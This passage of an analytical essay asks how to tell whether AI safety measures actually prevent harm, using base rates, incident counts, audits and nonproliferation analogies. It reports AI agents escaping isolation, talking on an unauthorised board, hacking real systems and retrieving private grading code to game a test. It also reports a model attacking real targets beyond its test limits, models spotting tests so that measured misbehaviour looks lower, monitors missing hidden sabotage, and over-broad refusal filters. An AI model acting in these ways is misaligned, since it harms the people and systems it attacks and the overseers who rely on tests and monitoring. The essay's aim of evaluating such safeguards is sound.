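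When an AI model causes no harm, it can be hard to tell whether safety measures or the model's limited abilities deserve the credit. The same problem arose over West Germany, where an alliance and a treaty might each have been enough to keep the country from building a nuclear bomb. But West Germany could expect its alliance to last for decades, whereas AI companies are spending heavily to remove the limits on their models' abilities.

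In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with a risk rating of "very low", partly because Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had limited abilities. Its reviewers thought Anthropic might be overconfident about monitoring. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

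METR changed its mind partly because nobody had publicly reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable released model, had automated research in any important field. The lack of such reports is better evidence than most non-events, because thousands of customers were using the model and anyone who had succeeded would have had good reason to announce it. If a model with this ability had a 90% chance of leading to an announcement by May, the absence of one was ten times as likely if Opus 4.6 lacked the ability as if it had it. This argument does not apply to Model 2, because nobody outside Anthropic uses it.

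Finding no misbehaviour is weak evidence that a model is safe if the model can hide what it does. If monitoring would catch 95% of a model's attempts at sabotage, finding none is 20 times as likely with a model that has never tried it as with one that has tried once. If the model can hide most of its attempts and monitoring would catch only 30%, finding none is only 1.4 times as likely. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A rating of "low" is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would often have given that rating when the risk was higher.

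### Two hundred and thirty years

Counting catastrophes could take centuries to show whether an AI safety rule works. Suppose a rule halves the risk of an AI catastrophe, from 2% a year to 1%. Few safety measures reduce risk that much. A year without a catastrophe is then 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, times as likely if the rule works as if it makes no difference. These ratios multiply from year to year, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 10 would take about 230 years without a catastrophe (ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.98)).

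| Years without a catastrophe | Likelihood ratio favouring the rule | Chance of such a run if the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 37% |
| 227 | 10 | 10% |

As the last column shows, even a rule that really halved the risk would have only a one in ten chance of building up that record. A single catastrophe would be two-to-one evidence against the rule having worked, cancelling the evidence from 68 quiet years. The calculation also assumes that the risk without the rule stays at 2% for more than two centuries, although AI models change substantially every few months.

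### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

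Commentators disagree about what this shows about the agents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and describes their tactics as learned. That may be right, but the isolation safeguard was supposed to stop the agents from communicating regardless of what produced their behaviour, and it did not.

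Suppose that before July a defender of such test environments had put the chance of a serious breakout at 0.1% a month, and a critic at 5%. A year without a breakout would have favoured the defender by only 1.8 to 1, whereas a single breakout favours the critic by 50 to 1. This evidence came without a catastrophe because the safeguard failed in a case where the damage was limited.

The break-in is also evidence about how independent the remaining barriers were. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, five agents used the work of other agents to run commands on the company's research computers, change the settings of an evaluation and retrieve private grading code. When agents can share what they find, 1,200 isolated environments may amount to one barrier. But the episode is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's products misbehave for ordinary customers, who don't use them in hacking tests. It also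 doesn't show how much a better safeguard would have helped, since measuring that requires running the same test with one in place.

### Counting smaller incidents

Lesser incidents are common enough to count. If a rule cut them from 100 a year to 60, the change would show within a year, because chance alone would produce a gap that large between two years only about once in 500 comparisons. But the drop would be evidence about catastrophes only if people reported incidents at the same rate in both years and lesser incidents rose and fell with grave ones.

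Reporting varies a lot over time. Until July 2026 Anthropic had disclosed no case in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own tests. After the Hugging Face break-in it searched about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three such cases. The models were supposed to be in simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a further set of records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR. A plot of disclosures by month would show a sudden rise that summer because Anthropic had searched its records, not because incidents had become more frequent.

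Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* challenges the report's central argument that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have revealed severe misalignment. It cites 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had open internet access, which no one at the company noticed until events at another company prompted a review.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity. An automatic filter passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is evidence that such incidents are rare, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The known cases may also have been the easiest to spot.

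A count of incidents needs a denominator, and the rate depends heavily on which one is chosen. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, but most of those runs probably gave the model no way to reach a real system, so they could not have produced an incident. The most relevant rate may be a much higher one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Its rate is roughly 10,000 times the rate of one in 47,000. The two counts use different definitions of an incident, but the opportunity to do harm probably accounts for much of the gap.

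Records kept outside the companies are thinner. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which works from news articles. Coverage of Anthropic's own risk report prompted the entry, so a company may add to the count just by publishing more about its problems. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. That should make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill, though companies still can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

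It is harder to test whether less serious incidents track catastrophes, because there have been no catastrophes to compare them with. Suppose that 80 of the 100 yearly incidents come from badly configured tests and 20 from agents working around correctly configured controls, and that only the second kind could lead to a catastrophe. A rule that halves the configuration errors would cut the total to 60 without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

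An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. A panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Preventing falls turned out to be a largely separate problem from preventing explosions.

People already disagree about which kind of AI incident they are looking at. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, quotes a critic who says Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from this. The AISI case is harder to explain that way because nothing was misconfigured. Incidents in which agents get past their limits resemble the catastrophes that Anthropic lists, so they are probably a better guide to those risks than complaints about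 offensive chatbots. But a model that could hide its actions would increase the danger without raising the number of recorded incidents.

Incidents also come in clusters. The four at Anthropic all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If 100 reported incidents come from ten separate faults, a fall to 60 is a fall from ten faults to six, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about 13% of the time.

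### A baseline stated beforehand

It is easy to revise an estimate of a danger after the outcome is known, so a claim that a safeguard reduced a risk is most convincing when somebody wrote down the expected risk beforehand. Companies have partly done this. Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The August report lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. Outsiders can later check whether an incident followed one of them, although Mowshowitz objected that the break-in at Hugging Face looked unlike any of the eight.

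The reports mostly lack numerical claims that could be proved wrong. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* examines the system card for Anthropic's November 2026 models. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult biological design problem, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No result scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that nobody had said which scores would have crossed it.

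The company's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is more definite, since it refers to a doubling of the pace of progress before AI assistance. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts METR's estimate in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values below and above the threshold. In the system card, Anthropic said the threshold had not been crossed, but on 10 November it said in a securities filing that it had been, basing this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already passed an early-warning version of the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was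 low.

A changing pace of progress also makes it misleading to compare one year with the next. Suppose that more capable models would raise the number of incidents in a year from 100 to 150, and that a new rule prevents 40% of them. The count falls from 100 to 90. Using last year as the baseline suggests that the rule prevented only 10% of incidents, and a sceptic may attribute even that to chance. Correcting for this requires a forecast of how many incidents the new abilities would have added, but METR's own staff had not expected a large acceleration. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Gains in ability are also becoming harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, its most concrete tests no longer capture them.

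Companies also use their rivals as a baseline. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the reports distinguish a model's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a world where competitors have similar models. Both figures are useful, but adding up marginal risks does not give the total risk. If five companies have equally dangerous models, and any one of them would expose the world to the same 5% risk, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing. The five marginal risks sum to zero while the world still faces a 5% risk, so overdetermination is a problem for assigning blame as well as credit.

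### Turning a safeguard off

The clearest evidence comes from running the same test with and without a safeguard, as engineers did when they set computers' clocks forward to the year 2000. AI developers can easily repeat such tests thousands of times, which no treaty organisation can do. Companies already run some tests with safeguards off to learn what a model does by default. Ryan's news article *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it".

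The AISI test is half of such an experiment. Mythos 5 went beyond its limits in 21% of 43 runs without the safeguards that Anthropic attaches to its public models. Nobody has published 43 matching runs with the safeguards. If none of those runs had gone wrong, a difference that large would arise by chance in about one in 400 experiments, which would be strong evidence that the safeguards worked. It would not show that they worked well enough, because by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 7% per run.

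Anthropic carried out a different kind of controlled comparison. Its researchers took a run in which the model attacked a real software project on GitHub and restarted it many times, with different models, from a point shortly before the attack. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Because the situation was identical each time, the difference must come from the models. Historians of the Cuban crisis cannot rerun it with a different officer on the submarine. But a replay only shows what happens from a chosen point onward, and the researchers chose this point because an attack had followed it.

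Models that can tell a test from real use could undermine all of this evidence. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI's newest model shows more signs of it than its predecessor. If a model misbehaves 10% of the time except when it identifies a test, and it identifies 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 2%. If its successor behaves no better in real use but identifies 98% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2%, and the company reports a tenfold improvement.

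The bias can also make measured rates too high. Kumari writes that Mythos 5's reasoning in the AISI case often justified attacking real targets by treating them as simulated. A model that takes everything for a test may do more harm in tests than in ordinary use, or it may behave the same way in both. Until researchers know which effect is larger, they can't simply correct the measured rates upward.

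### Rules that arrived at different times

When some companies or countries adopt a rule before others, researchers can compare how their incidents change. AI companies' safety frameworks seem to offer a starting point for this, since Anthropic and OpenAI published their first in 2023, Google in 2024 and Meta in 2025. In early 2026, METR assessed all four companies in the same month for the risk that AI agents used inside them might operate beyond human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot, but a series of such assessments would let researchers compare the companies over time.

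There are only a few companies, and they chose when to adopt their frameworks, as countries chose whether to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A company that worries about safety will probably adopt a framework early and take precautions unrelated to it. It may also search harder for incidents. Anthropic has published the results of a search through 481 million records, and a company that had not searched would appear safer.

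The companies also copy each other, which contaminates the comparison much as hidden help did before the year 2000. The break-in by OpenAI's agents led Anthropic to search its own files. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests, while Anthropic suspended many tests that needed it and began monitoring others in real time. When everyone tightens their precautions within a few months, there is no unchanged company to use as a comparison.

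It is hard to measure a safety law's effect by comparing countries or American states, because the same models are sold nearly everywhere. If a California law makes a developer improve its safeguards, people in Texas benefit too, so the two states could have the same rate of harm even if the law works. A model from an unregulated foreign company can also cause harm in a country with strict rules.

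Sudden policy changes might provide evidence, but they tend to be short. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them by the end of the month. Fable 5 had become available on 9 June, so the interruption lasted three weeks at most. At 100 incidents a year, about six would normally occur in three weeks, and a fall to three or four would be indistinguishable from chance.

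### Auditors with access to private files

Much of the evidence that could settle these questions is in companies' files. After the NSA's count of foiled plots, a board with access to classified files changed the public's understanding of what the agency had achieved. METR's work suggests that private evidence matters as much for AI safety claims, though it has not always moved the reviewers in the same direction. Non-public material helped them assess the February report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the August report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

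The October review was light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, although it cut nothing. The November study of research speed went much deeper, with four METR researchers spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. But the company redacted the most important evidence, which Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said could have helped competitors. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic complains that the study "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR calls for far more concrete evidence.

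Readers of such a study must trust the auditors' judgment of evidence that nobody else can see, so the auditors' independence matters a great deal. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time. One co-author of the November study received a job offer from Anthropic while working on it, and declined. METR now requires anyone in that position to withdraw. It has also acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties with people at the companies. The larger weakness is that each company decides whether METR can audit it. A company that dislikes a review can refuse the next one, so a record of favourable audits may reflect only which companies agreed to be audited.

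That may be changing. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is voluntary, and a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor finds. Anthropic has also said it will give six METR staff employee-like access to its premises and researchers. Continuous access should help most with the question in the October dispute, because an auditor who can watch a monitoring system on an ordinary day can check what share of planted faults it catches.

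### What the ratings of safety frameworks measure

Some organisations publish grades for AI companies, which journalists often treat as a measure of safety. In July 2025 two non-profits, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, rated how well the leading companies had identified and prepared for catastrophic risks. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reports that Anthropic ranked first in both ratings, with a C+ in one and 35 out of 100 in the other. The institute found that no company had a coherent plan for controlling increasingly powerful systems.

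These ratings largely measure commitments. They can show that a company has no plan for a danger it acknowledges, which is worth knowing before anything goes wrong. They cannot show how much harm a plan has averted, just as a country's signature on a nonproliferation treaty doesn't show whether it ever wanted a bomb. To link commitments to averted harm, someone would have to show that companies with better grades have fewer incidents for the same amount of risky use. Anthropic's grade could be accurate despite its incidents, but it does not excuse them.

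Commitments can also change faster than researchers can test them. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause on its own initiative if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy was a plan and contained no binding commitments. A researcher who compared later incidents with grades from 2025 would be measuring the effect of promises that no longer existed.

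### Acting before the evidence arrives

The case for acting now is that decisive evidence would arrive too late. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. This view is extreme even among people who worry about such risks, but someone with a much milder view could still think it reckless to wait for statistics.

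Action can be worthwhile even when the evidence is poor. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a rule that cut the annual risk from 2% to 1% would be worth $100 billion a year. Even if the rule had only a one in ten chance of working, it would be worth $10 billion a year, far more than a monitoring requirement is likely to cost.

Sceptics reply that these calculations are only as reliable as the 2% baseline. Essayists in Breakthrough Journal argue that people should examine the actual routes to catastrophe, and the assumptions behind precise-looking figures, before accepting sweeping measures. They expect the new risks to resemble old ones and the useful remedies to be more ordinary than either side supposes. If the true baseline were 0.02%, a rule that halved it would be worth $1 billion a year if it were certain to work, and $100 million if it had a one-in-ten chance of working. A baseline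 that low is not absurd. Proliferation forecasters were often far too pessimistic, and some of the recent alarm about AI rests on the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI published richer data on a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own pace.

Premature rules also have drawbacks that their proponents may not notice. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point for their own models. Amodei defends the filters partly on the grounds that the company has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for such weapons. Like the NSA's list of plots, this is a count of interventions, and it doesn't show how many of those people could have built a weapon or how many simply turned to another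 model. The filters may well be justified, because a single successful attempt could kill a great many people, but the number of blocked attempts can't establish that.

The two sides disagree least about measures that also produce evidence. Requiring companies to record incidents together with counts of use, run tests with safeguards on and off, and admit auditors costs little compared with developing a model, and the evidence would help sceptics as much as believers. They disagree most about a long pause in development, which might prevent a catastrophe but would stop researchers from observing the models whose danger is in dispute. If nothing went wrong during the pause, both sides could claim that this proved them right.
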